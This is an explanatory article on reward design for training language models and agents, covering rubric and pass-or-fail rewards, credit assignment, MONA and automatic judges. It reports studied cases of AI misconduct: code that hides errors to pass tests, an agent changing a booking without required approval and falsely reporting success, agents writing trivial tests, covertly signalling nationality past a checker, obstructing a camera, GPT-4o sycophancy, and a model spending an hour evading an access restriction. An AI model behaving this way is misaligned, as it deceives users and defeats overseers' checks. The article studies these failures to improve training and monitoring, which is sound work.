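For most other programming tasks, a grading model ranked the attempts that passed, and Xiaomi shifted credit toward the better ones. Suppose two of four attempts pass, so each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.5 and each failure has −0.5. The grader gives the better passing attempt a quality factor of 1 and the other a factor of 0.5, which lowers the second advantage to 0.25. Multiplying both by 4/3 restores their original total, giving about 0.67 and 0.33. The failures stay at −0.5, so a failed attempt never gets more credit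 than a passing one, however well made it is.

Xiaomi also compared training the smaller model on programming with and without this ranking. Without it, the agent's attempts grew much longer and more of them hit the length limit, which made it hard to keep improving the pass rate. Audits also found more workarounds that helped programs pass tests but made them harder to maintain, such as code that hides errors. With the ranking, the pass rate kept rising through step 52, and the changes to the code tended to be smaller and more precise. So ranking passing programs by quality seems to have helped the pass rate as well. The comparison used a batch size of 128, while the main run used 1,568, so the effect at full scale may differ.

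Adding rewards for partial progress creates a similar problem with weights. In an example from a developer guide by the chip maker NVIDIA, a coding agent earns 0.1 for choosing the right tool, 0.2 for a valid intermediate result, 0.3 for passing part of a test and 1 for completing the task, and it loses 1 for an unsafe action. NVIDIA warns that too many such rewards can teach a model to optimize the checklist instead of the task. With these numbers, an agent that always collects the three small rewards but never finishes earns 0.6, which is more than the 0.53 average of an agent that earns all four rewards one time in three and nothing otherwise. Completing the whole task through an unsafe action also earns 0.6, because the penalty only cancels the reward for finishing. If the unsafe action must never happen, a gate is better. NVIDIA recommends starting with a simple pass-or-fail reward and,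 before training, having people compare its scores with their own judgment on 50 to 100 outputs.

Developers can also avoid combining scores on the same output. DeepSeek-R1 used automatic checks for reasoning tasks and reward models for general requests. For DeepSeek-V4, the company trained more than ten specialist models and then trained one student model to imitate them by minimizing

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big).$$

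The student $\pi_\theta$ writes its own answers and learns to match the word probabilities of the relevant specialist $\pi_{E_i}$. $N$ is the number of specialists, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the same divergence that limited the policy in 2020. The weights $w_i$ now set the importance of whole areas, such as mathematics, so developers don't have to weigh an attractive style against a failed test in a single reward. But some requests, such as explaining a proof to a child, belong to two areas, and developers still have to decide which specialist the student should follow.

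### Two agents trained on rubrics and records

Scale AI tested rubric rewards on an agent that has to find and use the right tools, such as databases, calendars and customer records (Dumitru, Rane and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*). The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, on 3,000 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged each attempt against a rubric written for that task, and the reward was the share of essential items it met. The team then tested the model on MCP Atlas, a benchmark of similar tasks.

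| Measure on MCP Atlas | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rubric items covered | 23.5% | 30.4% |
| Tasks with a score of at least 0.50 | 15.8% | 31.9% |
| Tasks with a score of at least 0.75 | 7.7% | 17.3% |

Partial credit was probably important because the untrained model rarely succeeded. If the reward had required a score of 0.75, which each attempt had a 7.7% chance of reaching, all eight attempts in a group would fail 53% of the time, and GRPO would learn nothing from that group. The chance is higher if some tasks are much harder than others. With a rubric, an attempt that completes three of five essential steps gets a reward of 0.6 and one that completes two gets 0.4, so the policy can learn from the difference.

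After training, the agent repeated calls to the same tool less often and more often stopped when it had finished. It still failed more than four in five tasks at the higher threshold. Partial credit can also reward an attempt that is not useful to the user. In one sample run, the agent was asked to review support tickets and customer feedback. It correctly found who had written the first comment on a ticket and when that person had last logged in, but then looked for the feedback in a stock-price tool and wrongly reported that billing tickets had fallen by 100%.

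Microsoft instead rewarded an agent only when everything was right. Its ThinkingBox system, introduced by Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, simulates business tasks such as changing a hotel booking or processing an insurance claim. The agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools that change a database. When it finishes, a program checks the records, and the verdict is

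$$V(x,\rho)=\prod_{i=1}^{m}c_i(s_T,e,\rho).$$

Here $x$ is the task and $\rho$ is the run, the full record of the agent's actions and observations. The final state is $s_T$, the set of changes the agent made is $e$, and each of the $m$ checks $c_i$ is 1 or 0. One wrong or unauthorized change makes the reward zero. Different sequences of actions can earn the reward if they leave the same correct records.

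In one task, a traveler wants to move from a suite to a cheaper room, and company policy requires a manager's approval first. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) reports that the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B changed the booking without approval in 15 of 20 attempts and told the traveler that everything was done. A judge who read only the conversation might have rated the model highly. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning on tasks outside the benchmark, the model did not change the booking or payments in any of 20 attempts.

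Across the benchmark's 507 tasks, the average success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. The number of tasks the model completed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107, so much of the training's effect was to make success more consistent. The size of this second gain is uncertain because Li and colleagues also report that the model initially completed 10.9% of tasks, or about 55, in every attempt. They describe the trained model as surpassing GPT-6 Astra, which scored 58.3%, but each score has a standard error of about two points, so the difference could easily be chance.

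The database check covers little of what a customer might care about in a conversation. Only 30 of the 507 tasks also score the final message, for required disclosures, confidentiality and consistency with what the agent did. An agent could earn the full reward while being rude or confusing. The simulated customers were also cooperative and did not change their minds. A business that cared about these things would need another signal, such as human preferences.

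### Do gains on checkable tasks carry over to vague ones?

If training on mathematics and code also made models better at advice, writing and research plans, developers would need far fewer human judgments. Such improvement is plausible because checking facts, noticing contradictions and planning ahead are useful in both kinds of task. But the vaguer tasks also require knowing what people value, which models can't learn from correct answers to math problems.

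In the published stages of DeepSeek-R1's training, reinforcement learning on automatic checks raised the model's score on a mathematics contest by about 15 points but barely changed its results on two chatbot comparisons, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. The final stage, which added preference rewards, raised those results by about 25 and 17 points. This suggests that better reasoning did not by itself produce answers that the benchmarks' judges preferred. The final gains may overstate the improvement, because a model judges both benchmarks and DeepSeek used the Arena-Hard format to collect its training comparisons. The policy had therefore been trained on feedback from much the same judge.

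Moonshot tried a different way to transfer gains from one kind of task to another when training Kimi K2. It kept updating the critic with results from tasks that had automatic checks, hoping that learning to recognize correct solutions would make it better at judging open-ended answers. For example, a critic trained to detect unsupported steps in proofs might also detect them in essays. Kimi K2 did well on broad tests, but Moonshot did not publish a comparison with a critic trained without these updates, so their contribution is unknown.

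*MiMo-V2.6* reports gains on both checkable and less checkable tasks. Scores on Xiaomi's visual coding benchmark, which includes designing attractive websites, rose during reinforcement learning. On GDPval-AA, a version of the professional tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues collected, the larger model scored 1,673, while its predecessor scored 1,107. The gains could come from direct practice, because 13% of the reinforcement-learning tasks were about visual design, with models comparing the finished websites, and others were professional work scored with rubrics.

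Xiaomi found it hard to design reliable rewards for the vaguest tasks, such as scientific research and long game-development projects. For these, it fine-tuned separate teacher models on synthetic demonstrations, then had the main model learn from the teachers. It would have had less reason to do this if the skills learned from training on code had carried over well enough.

Gains can be uneven even between tasks with the same kind of check. Microsoft also trained a smaller, 9-billion-parameter model on ThinkingBox rewards. Its success rate rose from 19.9% to 41.9% on retail tasks, but only from 2.3% to 3.4% on IT and staff support tasks at a consulting firm. The model rarely succeeded at the consulting-firm tasks before training, so it may have lacked the skills that practice could strengthen. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, shows a similar imbalance. The largest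 model ranks first or second among open-weight models on most agent and coding benchmarks but is much weaker on expert-level science. These results compare finished models, so they do not show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

Training that improves part of a vague task may not improve the rest. *ArcANE* (2026) trained a model to play fictional characters at particular phases of their stories. Its overall score, given by a separate model, rose from 50.0 to 57.3 after fine-tuning on examples, to 60.2 after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and to 68.2 after reinforcement learning with a rubric for each phase. But on a measure of how the character changes between phases, reinforcement learning raised the score on one category of questions by 5.7 points and lowered the scores on the other two by 5.0 and 5.8. The reward covered only one phase at a time, so training did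 not reward the model for making the phases fit together.

These results suggest that some general skill carries over from checkable tasks to vague ones, but not enough for developers to stop judging vague tasks directly. To settle the question, researchers could train one model only on checkable tasks and another on both kinds, with the same starting point and amount of computation. People would then compare the models' answers to vague requests without knowing which model wrote them.

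### Missing comparisons and missing data

Developers rarely publish full-scale experiments that compare training with and without one ingredient, because each run is expensive. MiMo-V2.6's comparison of training with and without quality ranking is useful partly because such results are rare, but it tested only that ingredient, and only on programming tasks. Dumitru and colleagues credit the quality of their data and rubrics for the improvement, but they also shortened tool outputs and limited the number of steps, and they did not train a version with the same settings and a plain pass-or-fail reward.

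The organizations reporting these results also have an interest in them. Scale sells training data and built the benchmark on which the trained agent improved. Microsoft tested its trained agents on its own benchmark. Xiaomi used three internal benchmarks alongside public ones, and on one of these, about cybersecurity, its previous model had scored zero. None of this makes the results wrong, but independent groups would need the data and training settings to repeat them. Xiaomi has released some of its training tasks and software, and Microsoft has released the ThinkingBox system and its training framework, so replication is partly possible.

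Human preference data is the hardest part of this training for outsiders to study. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public datasets come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project. Many teams new to preference training avoid the cost of collecting such data by using AI feedback or an existing reward model.

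Researchers keep reusing the same few datasets. *EnGRICH* (2026), which trains a reward model using people's written critiques, uses 60,000 comparisons, of which 12,000 come with human critiques from HelpSteer3. The rest come from public collections, including one that Anthropic released in 2022. Lambert notes that preference data works best when it compares outputs from the model being trained or a closely related model. People's preferences among a 2022 chatbot's answers may be a poor guide to what they would prefer from an agent in 2026.

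## Long tasks: assigning credit and judging whole runs

A choice between two outputs carries at most one bit of information, whether each output contains 48 tokens or 10,000 actions. Even if a judge always picks the better run, that choice does not identify which actions made it better. This credit assignment problem gets harder as tasks get longer, even when the result is easy to judge.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on AI agents and finds that researchers often confuse the number of steps a task requires with the amount of text a model can read at once. An agent that summarizes its progress can finish a long task with a model that reads only short texts. A model that can read a million tokens gets no more information from a single verdict on a task than any other model does. The survey also observes that a signal about the outcome alone becomes less informative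 as tasks get longer, in both training and evaluation.

### One verdict for every action

GRPO, the algorithm many developers use with automatic checks, applies the same advantage to every token the model wrote during a run, as Yin, Yin and colleagues explain in *Self-Credit* (2026). In the earlier example, where 4 of 16 attempts passed, every token in a passing attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 and every token in a failing one gets −0.25.

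Suppose the task is to repair a program. One passing attempt opens the same file five times for no reason, and all five actions get 0.75. One failing attempt finds the cause of the bug but then breaks something else, and finding the cause gets −0.25. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes how training reinforces useless actions in successful runs and suppresses useful ones in failed runs.

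Over many attempts, these errors tend to cancel out. If every attempt reopens a file once, the credit for reopening adds up to $4\times0.75-12\times0.25=0$. If all four passing attempts and four of the failing ones find the cause of the bug, the credit for finding it adds up to $4\times0.75-4\times0.25=2$. The policy therefore eventually learns which actions help, but the number of attempts it needs grows with the length of the task.

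For a rough estimate, suppose a run has $T$ actions and each one independently adds a point to the final score or subtracts one. The other actions make the score vary by about $\sqrt{T}$ points, which hides the effect of any single action. Averaging over $n$ runs reduces this variation to $\sqrt{T/n}$, so it takes about $T$ runs to make it as small as the effect of one action, or 48 runs for 48 actions and 10,000 for 10,000. Real tasks can be easier, because a few actions often decide the result and a model can generalize from one action to similar ones.

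They can also be harder, because an untrained agent may almost never succeed. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter model attempt several long tasks, and 96.5% of the attempts failed. At that failure rate, a pass-or-fail verdict carries only about 0.22 bits of information on average. In 85.6% of the groups of attempts at the same task, every attempt failed, so those groups provided no training signal for GRPO.

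### What a budget for expert labels would buy

Longer runs make each label more expensive, but a developer might need fewer labels. A developer with $2 million that needs only 1,000 labels for long tasks can spend $2,000 on each, enough for about ten hours of an experienced software engineer's time. In that time the engineer can read a large change to a program, run it and look for hidden problems, and might judge it well without a debate or a trained critic. Even if each label took five working days, 100 engineers could finish all 1,000 in 50 working days, although this would cost $8 million at the same hourly rate.

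At $2,000 each, the 64,832 comparisons in the Reddit dataset would have cost about $130 million. The argument therefore works only if long tasks need about 1/65 as many labels as summaries did. It assumes that a model with a lot of preference training on short tasks needs only a few examples to extend what it learned to long ones.

This is plausible for qualities that short and long tasks share, such as following instructions and reporting results honestly, but less so for failures that rarely occur in short tasks. For example, an agent may keep following a plan after the user has changed the request, or take an early shortcut that causes problems hours later.

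Earlier results give some reason for doubt. Gao's reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance, although they lacked the head start the argument assumes. Ye and Benton's smallest fine-tuning runs began with 3,000 expert evaluations. A developer would also need to save some labels for later rounds of training, and with four rounds, each would get only 250.

The engineers could not supply the reward directly, either. Xiaomi's training produced about 25,000 attempts per step, so 1,000 labels would cover 4% of a single step. The labels would have to train an automatic judge, perhaps by correcting one that had already learned from many cheaper labels:

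$$r(x)=r_{\text{cheap}}(x)+\delta(x).$$

Here $r_{\text{cheap}}(x)$ is the score for run $x$, learned from hundreds of thousands of quick judgments, and $\delta(x)$ is a correction learned from the 1,000 careful ones. If hurried reviewers consistently overrate runs that end with a confident report, 1,000 careful labels might be enough to learn the correction, but that is less likely if they make a different mistake on each kind of task.

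An engineer with ten hours to judge a run would probably also ask an AI system to help read it. These ten-hour labels would then come from an AI-assisted judge, as in recursive reward modeling.

### Whether step labels are needed in theory

If the engineer spends ten hours reviewing two runs and records only which one is better, most of what they learned is lost. They could also mark which steps were good, as the annotators of math solutions did. The more a learner can work out from the final verdicts alone, the less these marks would add.

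Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, a learner can work out a great deal from the total reward for each run. In their model, every action earns a reward, but the learner sees only the total. It looks for the step rewards whose sums best match the observed totals, then trains a policy as if someone had supplied those step rewards.

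Suppose an agent takes route A or B in the first half of a task, reaches the same state either way, and then takes route C or D.

| First half | Second half | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | 0.9 |
| A | D | 0.6 |
| B | C | 0.5 |
| B | D | 0.2 |

A beats B by 0.4 whichever half follows, and C beats D by 0.3 whichever half comes before, even though nobody scored the halves separately. An opposite error in the estimate for C can't cancel an error in the estimate for A in every run, because A also appears with D.

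The general result bounds the error in the estimated value of a new policy $\pi$:

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi,\pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

$J(\pi)$ is the policy's true average reward, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is its average under the estimated step rewards. $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of runs, $\pi_{\text{off}}$ is the policy that produced them, $\mathcal R$ is the set of reward functions the learner considers, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The sign $\lesssim$ means the bound holds up to a constant factor.

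The coverage term $C$ is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the new policy takes an action in a state to how often the old one did. Suppose a task has 20 checkpoints, and the old policy chose between two actions at random at each one. If the new policy always picks the better action, it takes that action twice as often, so $C=2$. But it completes the sequence of 20 good choices $2^{20}$ times as often, or about a million. Earlier analyses of outcome rewards seemed to depend on this larger ratio, but Jia and colleagues show that $C$ is enough.

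The advantage depends on different histories leading to the same state. A language model's state normally includes everything it has written so far, so two runs that differ early never reach the same state later. In the table, this would be like seeing only A with C and B with D, so we couldn't tell which half made the difference. In the checkpoint example, $C$ would rise from 2 to a million. The paper acknowledges that the two ratios become essentially the same when each token counts as an action. The result fits tasks better when runs can share a state, such as a robot's position or the contents of a database.

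The proof also assumes that rewards add up across steps and that the learner's set of reward functions includes the true one. Even with these assumptions, guaranteeing the same error for a task with ten times as many steps requires 1,000 times as many runs under the bound, although this is an upper limit and fewer may be enough. Jia and colleagues extend the result to comparisons between runs, but there the bound grows exponentially with the range of possible total rewards. If one run is far better than another, people almost always choose it, so their choices don't show how much better it is.

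The theorem shows that, when its conditions hold, the difference in the amount of data needed with and without step labels grows at most polynomially with length, not exponentially, so step labels may still be useful in practice. It also assumes that the totals follow the true rewards. If the judge systematically misjudges finished work, the learner will divide the wrong total among the steps.

The same paper also examines step labels like those used in mathematics, which are based on how often a model succeeds from a given point. It proves that a learner can safely use an action's advantage, which is how much the action changes the expected result, but that using the expected result itself can lead to a poor policy. Suppose 80% of attempts succeed from the point an agent has reached. If each step's reward is the success rate, the agent collects 0.8 for every harmless extra step and does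 better by lingering than by finishing. Rewarding the change in the success rate instead gives it nothing for those extra steps.

### Rewarding a step only for its own merits

When the reward has errors, passing it back from later steps to earlier ones can also teach the agent to take early steps that make the later evaluation easier to satisfy. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking and proposes a way to remove the incentive for it.

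In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action $a$ in state $s_t$ that maximizes

$$r(s_t,a)+\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}\,r(s_k,a_k)\Big],$$

which is the immediate reward plus all expected later rewards, with $\gamma$ controlling how much the later ones count. The proposed method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, replaces this with

$$r^{I}(s_t,a)+r^{A}(s_t,a).$$

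Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer, because later outcomes don't affect the reward for an action.

In one experiment by the Google DeepMind team, an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. A language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Suppose that thorough tests earn 1 and the program then passes 60% of them, for a total of 1.6. Trivial tests also earn 1, because each is correct, and the program passes all of them, for a total of 2. Ordinary training therefore favors the trivial tests. With MONA, the agent's reward for writing tests is 1 in either case,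 so it has no reason to prefer the trivial ones, even if the overseer does not notice that they are too easy.

The results followed this pattern in all ten repetitions. Agents with ordinary training learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, and their programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. Agents trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. Both kinds of agent received the same reward for each step. So rewarding each step on its merits removes the incentive to influence later ratings, as Uesato's team hoped, only if training also keeps later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps.

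In the second experiment, an agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the agent learned to signal nationality through its tone. In one example, it described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. A second model that checked for mentions of nationality did not catch this. With MONA, the agent's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as is possible without that information.

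Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the checker's penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the agent still used tone instead. They suspect the model was reluctant to mention nationality from the start. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce a hidden signal, but not that the checker's penalty caused it.

The third experiment used a simple grid on which an agent earned a point for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a block going in, so an agent that obstructed the camera could score twice. An agent that optimized only its next step, guided by accurate forecasts, did the task as intended, while one that optimized over many steps obstructed the camera. When the researchers made the forecasts less accurate, the agent had to plan over more steps to do the task at all, but there was still a range in which it performed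 well without cheating.

### The limits and cost of approval

The overseer has to approve an action based on how good it looks in advance, not on what happens afterward. In one test with loan applications, the researchers replaced the overseer's forecast with the actual result of letting an unchanging copy of the model make the decision, and the agent learned to signal nationality to this copy. A better forecaster could also reintroduce the problem. For example, people betting on the agent's score might notice the hidden signal and predict a high score because of it, and the overseer would then approve the action without knowing why it worked.

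MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the agent could still write a program that recognizes each test and returns a stored answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. Smaller steps also require more judgments. At one minute per action, a person would need about 167 hours to approve 10,000 actions. MONA simplifies credit assignment by giving each action its own reward. In the experiments, language models and formulas supplied those rewards, not people.

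The method also prevents the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer does not understand. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that leading players first thought was a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. In the loan task, MONA gave up a possible 30 points of accuracy that the developers did not want. In a task with a reliable reward, all of the loss would be real. For this reason, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and preferred better monitoring.

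### How well models judge whole runs

If people cannot read every run, automatic judges must do it. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested these judges on Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of runs by tool-using agents. Both runs in a pair attempt the same task, and the judge has to pick the better one. The worse run often looks almost as good. It may claim to have used a tool that it never called, or repeat a failed call without changing anything.

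They compared three kinds of judge on a task where guessing would give 50% accuracy. Reward models that give each run a numerical score reached at most 69.2%. Models trained to compare two runs and explain their choice reached 66.5%, and general language models instructed to compare the runs reached 70.0%.

The paper reports that all three kinds of judge struggled and that accuracy fell sharply on long runs. Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens, but above 32,000 several judges did worse than chance. It fell most steeply for the general language models, probably because they had to read both runs at once. The longest single run has just under 30,000 tokens, so an input above 32,000 must combine two long runs, and there are probably few such inputs.

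Measured by the number of turns, meaning messages and tool calls, the pattern is different.

| Turns in the run | Language models as judges | Reward models that give a score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

On the longest runs, the scoring models were barely better than chance, while the language models did better on them than on the shortest runs. The kind of task also changes with length. Most of the very short runs test whether an agent avoids using a tool when it shouldn't, which many judges found difficult to assess. The scoring models did badly on long runs by both measures, though neither measure isolates the effect of length.

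The judges' mistakes matter for training because a policy could learn to exploit them. Some judges preferred an agent that made unnecessary tool calls to one that answered directly. Others rewarded an agent for completing its original plan after the user had changed the request, or for repeating a failed call unchanged. They also tended to overlook a safety violation at the end of a run that had gone well until then.

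A mediocre judge can still be useful for choosing among a few attempts. On a separate benchmark, Wang and colleagues had an agent make four attempts at each task. Choosing at random scored 49.3, and a perfect choice would have scored 61.5. The best judge's choices scored 55.1, closing about 48% of that gap, but this agent had not trained against the judge.

Three language models scored the runs to decide which was better in each pair, and a further check removed inconsistent pairs. Two people then independently judged 291 of the pairs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was between 0.71 and 0.86 for the four kinds of task. If chance agreement is 50%, they chose the same run about 86% to 93% of the time, far more often than labelers agreed on Reddit summaries. People could evidently judge these runs consistently when they had detailed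 criteria. But even the hardest planning runs averaged only about 6,500 tokens, much shorter than the attempts in Xiaomi's training, which averaged 110,000 to 150,000.

### Scoring each action from its effects

An agent's environment often shows immediately whether an action worked. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, opening a cabinet returns a description of its contents, and attempting an impossible action returns "Nothing happens". Several teams have used such replies to score each action.

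TRCA, the method of Zhang and colleagues, scores each action against a rubric that a language model writes before training for each type of task. An action earns points for revealing useful information or completing part of the task and loses points if the environment cannot carry it out. The reward for step $t$ is

$$r_t=(1-\lambda)\,F_t+\lambda\,(\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1}).$$

$F_t$ is the number of points for everything the action achieves, including things the agent has already done. $\Phi_t$ is the total for all positive rubric items the agent has met at least once, so the second part rewards only new progress. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.8 in the main experiments, so if finding a mug is worth 0.3, the agent earns 0.3 the first time and $0.2\times0.3=0.06$ if it finds the mug again. Training adds these rewards to the final pass-or-fail result.

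The method can therefore learn from failed runs. The team used human annotations and a language model as judge, and found that 72.2% of the actions in failed runs carried a useful signal. This figure is generous because it includes actions that were merely valid.

The table shows success rates for household tasks and for WebShop, a simulated online store.

| Task and model size | GRPO | Best other method | TRCA |
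|---|---|---|---|
| Household, 1.5 billion parameters | 77.9% | 91.7% | 92.0% |
| Household, 7 billion parameters | 83.3% | 93.3% | 94.5% |
| Shopping, 1.5 billion parameters | 71.4% | 75.5% | 78.4% |
| Shopping, 7 billion parameters | 75.0% | 80.3% | 83.8% |

All the step-level methods in the comparison try to solve the credit problem, and the best of them clearly beat GRPO. The differences between TRCA and its closest competitor are much smaller, and on the household tasks they are within the variation between repetitions. TRCA also learned faster than GRPO. On household tasks that involved moving two objects, the smaller model trained with TRCA succeeded 69.2% of the time after 3,840 training attempts, while GRPO reached 46.7% after 6,400.

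Huo and colleagues use a simpler method without a rubric. A program looks for phrases in the environment's reply and scores the action +1, 0 or −1, with a further penalty if the last several actions all failed or made no progress. The combined score raises or lowers the weight of the action's return, which is the sum of later rewards that the training algorithm already assigns to it. With this method, the smaller model succeeded on 95.3% of the household tasks but only 75.9% of the online store tasks, below the 78.7% of the best competing method.

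TRCA adds a reward to each step, so a useful action in a failed run can earn credit. Huo's team instead multiplies the existing return by a weight, so if a failed run earned nothing, its useful actions still get no credit. Their method is therefore better suited to reducing credit for useless actions in successful runs.

Comparisons between such papers need caution. Zhang's team reports a success rate of 86.7% and Huo's team reports 90.9% for the same competing method on the same household tasks, with the same smaller model. That difference is larger than most of the gains either team reports over its closest competitor.

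### Letting the agent assign its own credit

Some tasks give less obvious feedback. For example, a search engine returns documents whether or not the query was useful. Self-Credit, developed by Yin and colleagues at Meta, has the agent summarize its progress when its context fills up and cite the earlier turns that supplied important evidence. If the run succeeds, the method gives the cited turns extra credit.

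An agent could exploit this by citing everything, so the method compares citations across several attempts at the same question. A search gets extra credit if at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite it, but not if both kinds do. A search cited at least twice, but only in failed attempts, can get a larger penalty.

These comparisons identify actions that correlate with success, which may not be the actions that cause it. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, and two of the eight include a harmless but irrelevant search. There is a 21% chance that both of those attempts succeed, in which case the search gets extra credit. Running more attempts per question would make such accidents less common but would cost more.

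On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require many searches, the method beat the strongest competing one by 8.5 percentage points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 with a 32-billion-parameter model. The test set had 83 questions, so these gains are about seven and five questions. Gains of nearly five points on two other sets of research tasks make it less likely that the result is due to chance.

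### Few human judgments, and a shared source of error

None of these teams trained an agent on human judgments of its steps or whole runs, so they did not test whether 1,000 careful labels would be enough. Human annotators helped Zhang's team analyze failed runs, and Wang's team had people check a sample of its labels. The MONA experiments, the method from Huo's team and Self-Credit took training signals from models, programs and the environment.

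Chen and colleagues warn that the signals used to train agents and those used to evaluate them may share assumptions about what counts as progress. ALFWorld and WebShop limit this risk because a program checks whether the agent completed the task, but many long tasks have no such check. Suppose an agent that writes market research is trained with a rubric that awards a point for every relevant source it opens. The agent will learn to open more sources, and if developers evaluate it with a similar rubric, its score will rise even if its reports are no better.

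## What deployed systems have shown

In April 2025 OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, partly on users' ratings. The company then used ratings from other users to help decide whether to release the update. Problems that users' ratings didn't reflect could therefore go undetected in both training and evaluation.

### A reward for pleasing users

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On April 27 OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

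OpenAI trains these models with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of a user and added newer data. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is useful. But users sometimes favor an agreeable answer, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

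Changes that look harmless separately can together cause training to reinforce flattery. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.20 higher than a flattering one under the old rewards. Adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings shifts the gap by 0.15 toward the flattering answer, and a second change shifts it by another 0.10. Either change alone would leave the frank answer ahead, but together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.05.

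OpenAI tests many such adjustments one at a time and then evaluates the combined model. None of the tests it used to decide on this release measured sycophancy. The offline tests covered areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the safety tests mainly covered misuse by malicious users. In a small trial, OpenAI looked at users' ratings, their choices between answers and their usage patterns, and people seemed to like the new model. This was weak evidence, because training had already optimized the model for one of those measures. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the trial results, and later called this the wrong decision.

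The timing of the ratings also mattered. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone who is told that quitting their job is brave may press thumbs-up right away, months before they find out whether quitting was a good decision.

Afterward, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to give more weight to expert testers' impressions. It also committed to blocking a release over behavior problems even when user trials look good, and planned to test some updates on volunteers first.

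The rollback is good evidence that the update caused the problem, since the previous version gave more balanced answers, but it does not show which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report a comparison between models trained with and without the thumbs signal. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. The people supplying the feedback liked the result, unlike the labelers in 2020, who could see that the over-optimized summaries were terrible. Similarly, the evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained.

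### A model that kept trying

People who rate a chatbot's answer have read it, but when an agent works alone for hours, the user may see little of what it did. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a general-purpose model that the company designed to work autonomously for very long periods and that had recently disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI allowed limited internal use under monitoring, saw failures that its existing tests had not captured, and paused access.

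Many of the failures came from persistence. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one case, the model was told to report results only inside the company, but participants in the benchmark it was working on were supposed to publish theirs. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent about an hour finding a way past the restriction on outside access. In other cases, each action could look acceptable, but the sequence led to an outcome that nobody would have approved.

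Training on final results could produce such behavior, because it would reinforce successful evasions along with useful work. But OpenAI's account gives no details of the rewards, and the model may also have been capable enough to find workarounds that earlier models would have missed.

OpenAI turned the observed failures into new tests and reports that improving on these tests also led to safer behavior in use. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and it trained the new model to remember them better. The new model then stayed within its instructions for longer. This is the clearest link between training and behavior in the account, though OpenAI gives no figures for the improvement.

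OpenAI also added a monitor that reviews the whole run as it develops. It can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Automatic judges often fail to pick the better of two long runs, but this monitor's task is easier because it only has to detect when something deserves a person's attention.

To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new system caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low-severity. The replays were imperfect because the model did not always try the same thing again. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

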